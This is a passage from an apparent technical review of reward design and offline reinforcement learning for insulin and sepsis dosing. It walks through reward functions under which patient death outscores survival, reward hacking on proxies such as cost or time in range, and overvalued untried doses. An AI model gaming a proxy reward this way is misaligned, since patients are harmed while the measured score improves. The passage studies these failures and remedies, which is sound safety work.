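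The range of possible doses also affected safety. The program's output ran from negative to positive, and every negative value meant "give no insulin", so half of the range was harmless. When Fox and colleagues removed the negative half for one virtual child, the failure rate rose from 0% to 6.6%. Without that half, the program gives no insulin only when its output is at the very bottom of the range, and random variation during training nearly always pushes the output higher.

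They also scaled each patient's largest dose to that patient's usual insulin needs. Removing this scaling in four hard-to-control patients raised the median risk from 9.92 to 11.23.

More varied training data also lowered the failure rate in seven difficult patients, from 2.05% when every episode used the same random sequence of meals and sensor errors to 0.15% when each episode used a new one.

More training on a patient did not always make a policy safer. Policies transferred from another virtual patient caused no failures before they were adapted. After five rounds of training on the new patient (100 simulated days), 0.5% of runs failed. The rate then settled at 0.22%. Fox and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the policies too aggressive.

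That final 0.22% is 20 failures in 9,000 test runs. None occurred in the first 450, which covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment, so a study of ordinary size could have reported no failures.

Despite these problems, the finished policies did better than standard methods on the main measure. The conventional controller sets each dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Fox and colleagues tuned it separately for each patient to minimise the same risk score. In some versions the patient also announced meals, which the program otherwise had to infer from rising glucose. The table shows medians from Fox and colleagues, except in the last column, which shows the share of all runs that failed.

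| Method | Meals announced | Risk score | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time above 180 mg/dL | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | No | 8.86 | 1.98% | 24.71% | 0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 6.50 | 0.73% | 26.17% | 0.07% |
| Simulated manual dosing | Yes | 8.34 | 2.60% | 23.85% | 0.26% |
| Conventional controller | Yes | 8.31 | 3.23% | 18.74% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 4.24 | 0.00% | 22.36% | 0.00% |

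The learned policies had fewer lows but slightly more highs than the conventional controllers, as expected from a score that penalises lows more heavily. The advantage in failures is small. Without meal announcements, the failure rates of 0.07% and 0.12% amount to about 6 and 11 failures in 9,000 runs.

Fox and colleagues point out that the simulated patients could not eat to raise their glucose. They consider catastrophic failures serious but manageable in real life, where people commonly treat low glucose with carbohydrates, though someone asleep or unconscious cannot. The failure threshold of 5 mg/dL biases the figures in the other direction, because seizures and coma can occur well above it, so a run could include a medical emergency without counting as a failure.

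### When a per-step penalty makes death attractive

The same flaw can appear beyond insulin and the Magni function, whenever the patient's death ends the episode and the program keeps losing points while the patient is alive. A sepsis reward that subtracts a point for every hour of low blood pressure would have this structure. The score for each step can look reasonable, because the problem appears only when the program adds up the scores.

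An early death scores better than survival if

D + γⁿ · P < C

where D is the discounted loss on the way to death, n is the number of steps before the termination penalty applies, P is the size of that penalty, and C is the discounted loss from the best surviving course that the program has found. With no penalty, P is zero and the comparison is simply between D and C. In the worked example, D is about 600 and C is 1,760 for a patient stuck at 250 mg/dL.

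A designer can use this inequality to check a reward function before training. The check should use the patient who is hardest to control and the fastest way to end the episode, because death is most likely to earn more reward than survival in that case. A reward function can pass the check for average patients and still fail it for difficult ones.

A large enough penalty is also simple to calculate. Let c be the largest loss possible in a single step before the episode ends. The total discounted loss from surviving forever is at most c/(1 − γ), so with a penalty at least that large, ending the episode never gives a higher return than continuing. For Fox and colleagues, c is about 402 and the required penalty is about 40,200. If episodes have a fixed length and later rewards count in full, the required penalty is c times the number of steps remaining.

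The alternative is to add at least c to every reward, so that none is negative. For the Magni function, this means adding 402, not 100. But positive rewards create a different problem when an episode can end well. If a sepsis episode ends when the patient leaves intensive care, a bonus for every hour rewards the agent for delaying recovery. A termination penalty that applies only to death avoids this.

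The check also has to cover any changes the software makes to rewards before learning from them. Many programs standardise rewards by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If the average is positive, subtracting it shifts some positive rewards below zero, which can bring the flaw back.

### Guards in later insulin studies

Several later designs include this kind of protection. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* ends an episode when glucose goes below 10 or above 600 mg/dL and subtracts 2 points for every remaining step. The penalty is meant to make early termination "strictly worse". The reward also includes a small bonus for not intervening while a patient's glucose is in range.

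The arithmetic mostly supports that claim. In this design, an agent that leaves high glucose untreated loses 0.005 points per step for each mg/dL above 180. At 250 mg/dL it loses 0.35 points per step, far less than the penalty for ending the episode early, which is 2 points for each remaining step. The loss from high glucose reaches 2 points per step only at 580 mg/dL, just short of the cut-off. But the penalty for ending the episode shrinks as fewer steps remain. With five-minute steps, the penalty for a death is 576 points at the start of a one-day episode and at most 24 in the final hour.

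Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) combined the two repairs in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They shifted a similar risk score so that rewards are positive between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and they subtracted 10,000 points if glucose went below 10 or above 600. The shift alone would not be enough, since a patient at 250 mg/dL still loses about 10 points at every ten-minute step. Over a full two-day episode, the loss is about 2,800 points, well below the 10,000-point penalty.

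The penalty for death is not large enough for every patient if later rewards count in full. A patient whose blood glucose stayed above roughly 410 mg/dL for the whole two days would then score worse than one who died at the start. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the penalty is large enough even for a patient who stays at 600 mg/dL. The rewards were standardised before offline training, but they included the penalty, so it remained in the data.

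Frost and colleagues also reported the share of episodes that ended early as a separate outcome. This is a useful safeguard because it shows when a policy's total score improves while more of its patients reach a fatal glucose level.

The code for *Offline RL for Safer Glucose Control* shows why a penalty cannot simply be copied from another study. A script that tunes a conventional controller subtracts 100,000 points if a run ends early, the same penalty that Fox and colleagues used. But it adds up rewards over 4,800 three-minute steps (ten days) without discounting. A patient who stays at 280 mg/dL loses 25 points per step, or 120,000 in total, so an immediate death would score better. The two scores are equal at about 265 mg/dL. The script also protects against this problem by ranking only the runs that last the full ten days.

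Ending episodes at milder glucose levels makes the check more important. *Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (2025) stops an episode when glucose goes above 300 or below 50 mg/dL, and gives negative rewards at 160 or higher and from 0 to 70. A program could reach the upper limit by withholding insulin after a large meal. If stopping has no separate penalty, a program treating a patient stuck at 200 mg/dL scores better by quickly pushing glucose past either limit than by continuing treatment. The design's positive rewards for good readings help only if the program can get the patient back into range.

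*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) states the requirement in plain language before anyone writes a formula. One description of a glucose task requires the program to absolutely avoid any state that ends the simulation or kills the patient. Another treats insulin and low glucose as financial costs and calls for a catastrophic negative value if the patient dies. Without that penalty, a policy of never giving insulin would cost nothing, even after it had killed the patient.

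None of these repairs covers a death that would occur after the episode's time limit. Insulin given in the last hour of a simulated day acts mostly after the day ends, so the episode is over before the resulting low blood sugar can occur and be penalised. This may be one reason Fox and colleagues found that overly short training episodes could produce dangerous policies. A designer can deal with this by programming the two kinds of ending differently. When the patient dies, the program should set the value of the future to zero and apply the termination penalty. When time runs out, it should instead add its estimate of the value of the patient's final state, including the insulin that has yet to act.

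## Rewards that measure something other than the patient's health

The early-death flaw came from adding up scores over an episode that could end too soon. A reward function can also go wrong by scoring something other than the patient's health. Health is hard to measure from one step to the next, so designers use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on what the designers want.

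### Three causes of the same overdose

Suppose a pump gives 3 units of insulin at bedtime to an adult who uses 47 units a day and whose glucose is 150 mg/dL. By the simulator's rule of thumb, glucose falls to about 41 mg/dL, which is dangerous for someone asleep. The program could have given this dose for any of three reasons:

- It was exploring. Its value estimate for 3 units was low, but it gave the dose to learn the effect.
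- Its value estimate was wrong. The reward function penalised low glucose heavily, but the program had not yet linked the dose to a low that came three hours later.
- It was reward hacking. The program predicted the fall correctly, but its reward function penalised only readings above 140 mg/dL, so a reading of 41 cost nothing.

An engineer can find out why the program chose an unsafe dose by comparing the return the program estimated for it with the return the dose actually earned. In an exploratory mistake, the estimate is low. If the program overestimated the dose's value, the estimate is high but the return is low. In reward hacking, both are high.

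Turning off exploration prevents exploratory mistakes, and more data usually corrects a wrong estimate, but neither helps with reward hacking. A program that uses more data to predict glucose better will give the 3 units more reliably.

Reward hacking can also involve what the program chooses to measure. Riachi and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that orders blood tests as well as treatment. If signs of a worsening infection lower its reward, it can score better by not ordering the tests that would reveal them.

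*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three types. In misweighting, the proxy covers the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalizing low glucose too little. An ontological error replaces the goal with a different quantity, such as blood pressure in place of blood flow. A scope error measures the right thing over too narrow a range, such as survival only to day 90.

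### Health risk as a proxy for cost

Pan and colleagues tested an insulin program on simulated patients from Fox and colleagues. They trained neural networks of different sizes on a proxy reward, a standard score of health risk from low and high glucose. The "true" reward was the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit for low glucose and $0.32 for each unit of insulin.

The larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia more than the smaller ones, but they also gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues therefore counted the case as misaligned. The change was gradual, unlike the sudden shift in behaviour they saw in some of their traffic and pandemic simulations.

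The larger networks in this experiment did better when judged by health, and failed only from the viewpoint of a patient who would accept more risk to save money. The experiment does not show a harmful dose, let alone a lethal one. One emergency visit costs as much as 4,200 units of insulin, or about three months' supply for an adult on 47 units a day. If a larger network gave 5 extra units a day, the extra insulin would cost $584 a year and would have to prevent a visit about every 2.3 years to pay for itself.

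The paper's text and cost calculation make clear that health risk was the proxy, although a summary table lists minimising health risk as the objective.

### Low cost as a proxy for health

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) swapped the two rewards, using a proxy that favoured low cost and a true reward that measured health risk. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) identifies this measure as the Magni function.

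Laidlaw and colleagues describe the proxy as the monetary cost of insulin, while *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as the cost of insulin and hospital visits. Including hospital visits may not protect the patient much, because Pan and colleagues priced only visits for low glucose. If *Repairing Reward Functions* kept that formula, withholding insulin would reduce both costs, and high glucose would add no cost.

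The starting policy was a neural network trained to imitate a conventional controller. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it further on the proxy, either alone or with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
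| Proxy, with a penalty for changing the doses given in each state | −74.8 |
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for changing the states reached | −54.7 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for changing the states and doses reached | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone left patients with a health score more than eight times worse than under the starting policy. With a penalty on changes in both states and doses, training on the same proxy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The patients were simulated, and the harm came from too little insulin rather than an overdose.

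The penalty on doses alone failed because small changes add up. A pump that delivers 47 units a day over 288 decisions gives about 0.16 units at a time. Cutting each dose by 10% removes 0.016 units, so a penalty that compares doses one at a time stays small. Over a day, the cuts add up to 4.7 units, enough insulin by the rule of thumb to lower glucose by 170 mg/dL. Glucose would rise by less than that without it, since the kidneys remove some of the excess, but the insulin shortage continues the next day. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy giving slightly less insulin produced typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

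They also proved that a broad family of penalties on dose differences cannot guarantee any improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, the starting policy has a small chance at each step of permanently leaving a good state, and the new policy doubles that chance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance rises from 1% to 2%. The policies are almost identical at any one step, but after discounting, the new one spends a third less time in the good state.

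### A definition based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under the behaviour they have in mind. They therefore require a proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a starting policy:

r = average of [(P − P̄)/σ_P · (H − H̄)/σ_H], with r > 0

P is the proxy reward and H is the true reward. P̄ and H̄ are their averages under the starting policy, and σ_P and σ_H are their standard deviations. The overall average covers the states and doses that the starting policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

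By this definition, a reward function that penalises good health is not a hackable proxy, because it was never correlated with health. The definition also explains why a proxy can look sound in testing. A competent controller almost never lets a patient's glucose stay at 400 mg/dL, so the proxy and the health score can be correlated under that controller even if they differ completely for such a patient.

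Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the change in true reward:

gain in H ≥ (1/r) · [gain in P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's mix of states and doses has moved from the old policy's. It is the average of (new share ÷ old share − 1) over the states and doses that the new policy produces. χ² therefore becomes very large when the new policy often reaches a state that the old one rarely reached.

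If r is 0.8, the proxy improves by one standard deviation and χ² is 1.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If the new policy instead keeps glucose above 300 mg/dL half the time, while the old one did so 1% of the time, χ² is at least 24. With the same r, the proxy would then have to improve by almost three standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any benefit. If the new policy reaches states that the old one never did, the bound doesn't guarantee any benefit, however much the proxy improves.

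Liu and colleagues call this guarantee weak. They calculated the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, r, and trained policies against it. Their formula guarantees a gain of 0.5 in the first example, rather than 0.41. But nobody can know r without the true reward. They report no principled way to choose it and settled on 0.9 for the glucose task after trying a range of values. They also note that the earlier study used the true reward to pick its penalty strength, which a hospital with only the proxy could not do.

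The penalty also relies on an estimate. A second neural network learns to distinguish the new policy's states and doses from the old policy's, and its output gives the ratio in χ². Liu and colleagues trained this network more thoroughly, which lengthened training on the glucose task from about 7 hours to 37. It then detected no states in that task that the starting policy had never visited, but they caution that it may have missed rare ones. Fatally low blood glucose is a rare event that it could miss. The bound also applies to average reward, so a policy could improve the average and still occasionally give a lethal dose.

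### Harmful doses under common clinical rewards

Four measures come up repeatedly in dosing research: survival at 90 days, organ-failure scores, blood pressure targets and time in the healthy glucose range. A harmful dose can improve any of them. Of the examples below, only the organ-failure one comes from a policy that researchers trained. The others are hypothetical, and their numbers are invented.

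One common reward gives the program +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −100 if the patient has died, with no reward at earlier steps. Suppose the usual vasopressor dose gives 80% survival at 90 days and 70% at one year. A higher dose raises 90-day survival to 81%, but damage to the heart and kidneys cuts one-year survival to 65%. The average score rises from 60 to 62, although more patients die within the year.

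*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, adds that 90-day mortality also depends on factors outside medical care, such as a patient's socioeconomic status. If poorer patients also tend to receive different doses, training can overestimate or underestimate the dose's effect on mortality.

**Organ-failure scores.** The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rises as more organs fail. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis program that learned from hospital records under a reward that penalised high and rising SOFA scores. It recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Its designers attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the records. Other researchers pointed out that the severely ill patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and had high SOFA scores, and that there were almost no untreated patients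 to compare them with. The program therefore associated strong treatment with low reward. This failure is documented only in the program's recommendations, and it came partly from the data.

SOFA also counts treatment as a sign of organ failure. Low blood pressure without a vasopressor scores 1 point, while a patient on the vasopressor noradrenaline scores 3 or 4. In a hypothetical case, a program could therefore lower the score at the next step by stopping the drug, even if the patient's organs need it.

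Some sepsis rewards combine a final reward for survival with terms for the SOFA organ-failure score and lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that penalises organ failure at every step. Such a reward needs the same check for early death as the insulin rewards.

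A safer way to add intermediate rewards is potential-based shaping, which adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

at each step, where Φ is any score of the patient's state, such as an estimated chance of survival. Successive terms cancel, so if Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the additions come to the same total for every policy that starts from the same state. They can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Riachi and colleagues note that the sepsis rewards they examined do not have this form. Shaping cannot repair a bad final goal, though. If 90-day survival is the wrong target, the best policy is still wrong.

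Suppose a program earns a point for every four-hour block in which average blood pressure is at least 65 mmHg. Pressure is roughly blood flow multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. A patient short of fluid has a flow of 5 litres a minute and a resistance of 11, which gives a pressure of 55. A large vasopressor dose raises the resistance to 17.5 but strains the heart, which then pumps only 4 litres a minute. The pressure reaches 70, so the program earns its point even though the organs receive 20% less blood. Giving fluid might have raised both pressure and flow.

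**Time in range.** Many diabetes studies report the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. As a reward, it treats a reading of 35 the same as a reading of 181. Compare two days of 288 readings each:

| | Ordinary dosing | Aggressive dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in range | 228 | 252 |
| Readings at 200 mg/dL | 60 | 30 |
| Readings at 35 mg/dL | 0 | 6 |
| Time in range | 79% | 88% |
| Magni risk from readings out of range | 410 | 829 |

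Aggressive dosing scores best on time in range, although it leaves the patient with half an hour of severe hypoglycaemia. The Magni function reverses the ranking. Tejedor Hernandez and Myhre found in *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* that changing the reward function can dramatically change the outcome of training.

The constructed cases show that a reward permits a harmful dose, but a program trained on that reward may not learn to give it. For example, a program that can choose only among small doses may never reach the dangerous ones.

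### Whether a better reward solves the problem

The evidence partly supports the view that all these failures come from bad formulas and can be fixed by writing better ones. Replacing time in range with the Magni function fixes the glucose example, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on the true reward did best.

But a better formula has to weigh one harm against another, and data cannot determine the weights. Suppose 80% of patients survive on the usual vasopressor dose and 2% lose fingers or toes, while on a higher dose 81% survive and 20% lose fingers or toes. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the higher dose gains an average of 2 points from survival. If the designers subtract w points for the loss of fingers or toes, it also loses an average of 0.18 × w. The program chooses the higher dose if w is below about 11, and the usual dose if w is above it.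 A large trial could measure all four percentages precisely without determining the right value of w, which depends on how much people mind each outcome.

The Magni function contains judgements of the same kind. It penalises one reading of 35 mg/dL about as much as 15 readings of 200. A patient who lives alone might want a heavier penalty for lows, while one who already has eye damage might worry more about highs. The disagreement in Pan and colleagues' experiment was over money.

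Three units of insulin at bedtime for someone who needs none is a bad dose under any reasonable reward weights, so a designer who leaves low glucose out of the reward has made a mistake, not a value judgement. Better rewards can rule out many of the worst doses, but no single formula will be right for every patient.

Designers who score each goal separately still have to decide how much each one matters. Riachi and colleagues describe a program for ordering blood tests that keeps separate scores for organ failure, information gained, cost and whether treatment followed. It orders a test only if that improves every score, after an allowance that the designers set for each one, so the allowances act as weights. The program also judges tests by organ-failure scores, which a blood test cannot change. Sicker patients have more tests and higher scores, so the records wrongly make frequent testing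 look harmful. Hard limits on doses avoid some of this weighing, but someone still has to choose the limits.

*medR* (2026), which uses language models to design clinical rewards, reports that the field has no guidelines for designing effective ones.

### Learning the reward from clinicians

*Beyond Prediction* reports growing calls for clinicians to help design rewards from the start. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from treatment records, by searching for a reward function that would make the clinicians' decisions the best ones.

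The main difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same decisions. Riachi and colleagues describe a study that estimated seven reward weights for decisions about ventilators and sedatives. Its policy matched clinicians' ventilator decisions 99.6% of the time and their sedative doses 54.2% of the time. A policy with seven equal weights, which were very different from the estimated ones, had match rates of 99.7% and 53.5%. Agreement with clinicians is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

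The method also assumes that clinicians' decisions are close to the best possible, which makes it hard to learn anything better. Learning only from patients who did well avoids copying some bad decisions, but it leaves many of the sickest patients out of the data, and a wrong dose is most dangerous for them.

Tan and colleagues instead learned from clinicians' discharge summaries. A large language model read the summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis and scored each stay from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 meant death, 3 survival with severe unresolved problems, 4 partial recovery and 5 good recovery. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

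Tan and colleagues then trained a reward function to give better-scored stays a higher total. In their method, the probability that stay i is better than stay j is

exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

where R is the sum of the learned rewards over the stay. If one stay totals 2 points more than another, the formula gives an 88% chance that it was the better one. Training puts more weight on pairs whose scores are further apart and on summaries that say more about sepsis treatment.

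This reward captures differences between survivors that a reward for survival alone misses, but it still depends on value judgements. The scale ranks any survival, however poor, above any death. It also makes the step from death to survival with severe problems (2 to 3) the same size as the step from partial to good recovery (4 to 5). Someone who would rather die than survive in a near-terminal condition would disagree with both choices.

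Tan and colleagues trained a policy offline on this reward and checked whether patients did better when their clinicians' doses were closer to its recommendations. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with about 62% higher odds of death, compared with about 65% for a policy trained on survival alone. Disagreement with the new policy was also associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, the strongest link among the rewards they tested. The pattern held, though more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

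Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations in hospital records. Differences in how sick patients were could produce them even if following the policy did not help. The policy mostly recommends low or moderate doses, so clinicians disagree with it most when they give high doses, which they do when patients are deteriorating. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how they worsened later. Tan and colleagues compared their policy with one that picks doses at random, which does not test for this problem. A policy that always recommends no treatment would be a better comparison. If disagreement with that policy also predicted death, the association would reflect who receives high doses more than which doses are safe.

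## Learning from patient records and the overvaluing of untried doses

A program with a well-designed reward can still recommend a harmful dose if it wrongly predicts what the dose will do. Offline learning avoids experiments on patients, but the program still compares every dose it could recommend, and it can only guess at the effects of doses that no clinician in the records gave to a patient in that condition.

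A combination of condition and dose has data support if it occurs often enough in the records to estimate its effect. Increasing an insulin drip by 5 units an hour may be common when glucose is 400 mg/dL and absent when it is 80, because clinicians know it would be dangerous at that level. The most harmful combinations are therefore often missing from the records. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled 376,310 insulin decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients and removed every rate change above 5.5 units an hour to keep trained programs within a safer range. The limit is the same at every glucose level, so it still allows an increase of 5 units an hour when glucose is 80.

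*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates of unfamiliar actions. In online learning, the program eventually corrects such an error by trying the overvalued action, getting a bad result and lowering its estimate. In offline learning, the program never gets that result, so the error remains.

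### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose that in some condition one dose is well tested and has a value of 0. Ten other doses never appear in the records. Each would really have a value of −50, and the program's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 40. The errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so no single estimate is biased. But the program picks the highest of them. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages

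−50 + 1.54 × 40 ≈ +12

This is 62 points too high, and it beats the well-tested dose. Each of the ten untried doses has an 11% chance of an estimate above 0, so at least one estimate will be above 0 in about 67% of such conditions. In those cases, the program would prefer a dose that is really 50 points worse.

The problem gets worse with more untried doses. With a hundred, the highest estimate averages about +50. Smaller errors reduce the problem considerably. With ten doses and a standard deviation of 20, the highest estimate averages −19, and an untried dose is chosen only 6% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because a neural network's errors tend to be similar for similar doses. If the ten doses behave like three independent ones, with the original standard deviation, an untried dose is still chosen 28% of the time.

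### How the error spreads

Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state to update the estimate for the current dose, so the error spreads from untried doses to doses with plenty of data. In the example, the highest of all eleven estimates averages about +16, because it can't fall below the well-tested dose's estimate of 0. Suppose the well-tested dose earns no reward and always leads to another condition like this one, and the discount factor is 0.99. Its true value is 0, but one update raises its estimate to about +16.

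Further updates raise it again. If the estimates for the untried doses stay where they are, the error levels off at about +55, because few of those estimates are higher than that. But when training raises one estimate in a neural network, estimates for similar doses usually rise with it. If they all rise equally, the error B settles only when

B = 0.99 × (B + 15.9)

which gives a B of about 1,570.

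Fujimoto and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two programs with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data was being collected. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert controller. The program that didn't control the robot soon chose actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

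### Four ways to limit the error

Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum covers every available dose. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, narrows that maximum:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), using only doses a′ recorded in state s′

In the example, this removes the ten untried doses and leaves the correct value of 0. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the method does at least as well as the behaviour policy (the decisions that produced the records) if an action always has the same result in the same state, which is not true of patients.

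A dose counts as recorded even if one patient received it once. Suppose results for the same dose vary between patients with a standard deviation of 40. The highest estimate among ten bad doses with one record each then averages a misleading +12, the same as for ten untried doses. With 100 records each, the typical error shrinks to 4 points and the highest estimate averages −44.

Patients' conditions almost never repeat exactly, so the practical version trains a second network to generate doses like those that clinicians gave in similar conditions. The program draws n candidate doses from this network, adjusts each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It imitates the clinicians when n is 1 and Φ is 0, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are very large.

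Conservative Q-learning keeps all the doses but changes the loss, which is the error score that training minimises. In the version most relevant here, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the average over the records of

α · [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] + ½ · [Q(s, b) − target]²

where b is the recorded dose, the sum covers all doses, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first bracket is close to the gap between the highest estimate and the recorded dose's estimate. If an untried dose has an estimate of +12 and the recorded dose has 0, the bracket is about 12, and training lowers the first estimate and raises the second. Once the untried dose is well below the recorded one, the bracket is almost zero. The second part is the usual correction from data, and it applies only to recorded doses.

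Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. This result applies to the average over the doses the policy gives, so the estimate for an individual dose can still be too high. The proof also assumes that every dose appears at least occasionally in every recorded condition, which is false for doses nobody gave.

Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating unrecorded doses while it learns values. In Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, the program first learns a value V(s) for each state by minimising

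|τ − 1[u < 0]| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

over the recorded doses. The term 1[u < 0] equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, so a τ above 0.5 gives more weight to doses that did better than V. The program then replaces the usual target with r + γ · V(s′). Suppose that 90% of patients in some condition received a dose worth −30 and 10% received one worth 0. A τ of 0.5 gives the plain average, −27. A τ of 0.9 gives −15 and a τ of 0.99 gives −2.5. However high τ is, V never exceeds the best recorded estimate.

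Q averages the outcomes that followed each dose, so one lucky recovery after a bad dose has less influence than if the program used only the best outcome. The program then learns a policy by imitating the recorded doses, weighting each by exp(β · (Q − V)). When β is small, this is close to ordinary imitation, and increasing β gives more weight to doses with a higher Q − V.

The simplest remedy is a penalty for departing from clinicians' choices. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added one to an existing algorithm called TD3, and the combination is known as TD3-BC, for "behaviour cloning". As *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) writes it, the policy maximises the average of

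Q(s, π(s)) − α · (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded dose. This changes how the program chooses its policy. Suppose that the estimate wrongly rises by 10 points for every unit of insulin above the clinician's dose. With an α of 5, the policy gives 1 unit too many, and with an α of 50 it gives 0.1. The penalty can also go into the value estimate, as *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, so that the program counts future departures as well.

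When clinicians disagree, a squared penalty can favor a dose that none of them gave. If half of them give a certain kind of patient no drug and the other half give 4 units, the penalty is smallest at 2 units. Batch-constrained Q-learning can avoid this if its generating network has learned both practices.

All four methods focus on whether the dose is familiar, but a series of familiar doses can still lead to an unfamiliar patient condition. Kumar and colleagues note that a policy in use may reach new states that training never evaluates. One example is Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin experiment, in which small dose cuts added up.

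### Offline insulin policies in the simulator

*Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2023) was the first broad test of these methods on insulin. It used the 30 virtual patients in the open copy of the UVA/Padova simulator. For each patient, a conventional controller produced 100,000 records, one every three minutes, covering about 208 days of treatment. The programs learned from these records to set the background insulin, while a fixed formula set the mealtime doses. The reward, including the termination penalty, was the same one Fox and colleagues had used.

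Each method had three training runs per patient and three ten-day tests per training run, which makes 270 tests in all. The table gives the average results.

| Method | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Conventional controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
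| Online reinforcement learning | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC gave the best combination of results. Its patients spent almost an hour more in range each day than under the controller it had learned from, and slightly less time in hypoglycaemia. Batch-constrained Q-learning kept glucose in range for about as long but allowed 14 minutes of low glucose a day, compared with 3 for TD3-BC. Conservative Q-learning had the fewest lows, but its patients spent less time in range than under the original controller. Its Magni risk, the measure it was trained on, was still lower than the controller's.

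The comparison with online learning exaggerates the benefit of learning offline, because Emerson and colleagues tested the last version of the online policy, whereas Fox and colleagues had avoided nearly all failures by carefully choosing which version to use. The comparison with the conventional controller also slightly favors the learned policies, which received information about recent meals. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain.

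The absence of failures is encouraging but does not rule out rare ones. A policy that fails 0.22% of the time, the rate Fox and colleagues found after adapting policies to new patients, would still have a 55% chance of passing all 270 tests. The simulator's 2008 equations also underestimate how often low blood sugar occurs.

Emerson and colleagues added random noise to the controller's doses and a 10% error to its carbohydrate estimates, so their training data covered a wider range of treatment than ordinary records do. This gives the algorithm evidence about more doses, but deliberately adding noise to a real patient's treatment would itself be exploration.

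TD3-BC needed about 100 days of records to beat the controller, and did poorly with about 21. In another test, the sensor sometimes failed for up to half an hour, and the researchers filled the gaps with the target glucose level. Time in range fell by 7.3 percentage points, perhaps because the program could not distinguish a filled gap from a real reading.

### GUIDE and other recent tests

In April 2026, *GUIDE* reported results for 25 adults with type 1 diabetes who used automated pumps. Once an hour, the program could recommend doing nothing, eating 5 to 50 grams of carbohydrate, or injecting 2 to 15 units of insulin. Its best method combined conservative Q-learning with a penalty for departing from recorded actions. It kept glucose in range 85.49% of the time, compared with 77.41% in the participants' histories.

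The 25 people supplied past data, but none of them followed the program's advice. The team used each person's data to build a separate glucose-prediction model, then used these models both to generate the "offline" training records and to test the finished policies. The simulated patients followed every recommendation exactly. The 8-point gain is therefore the difference between simulated results and real-life results.

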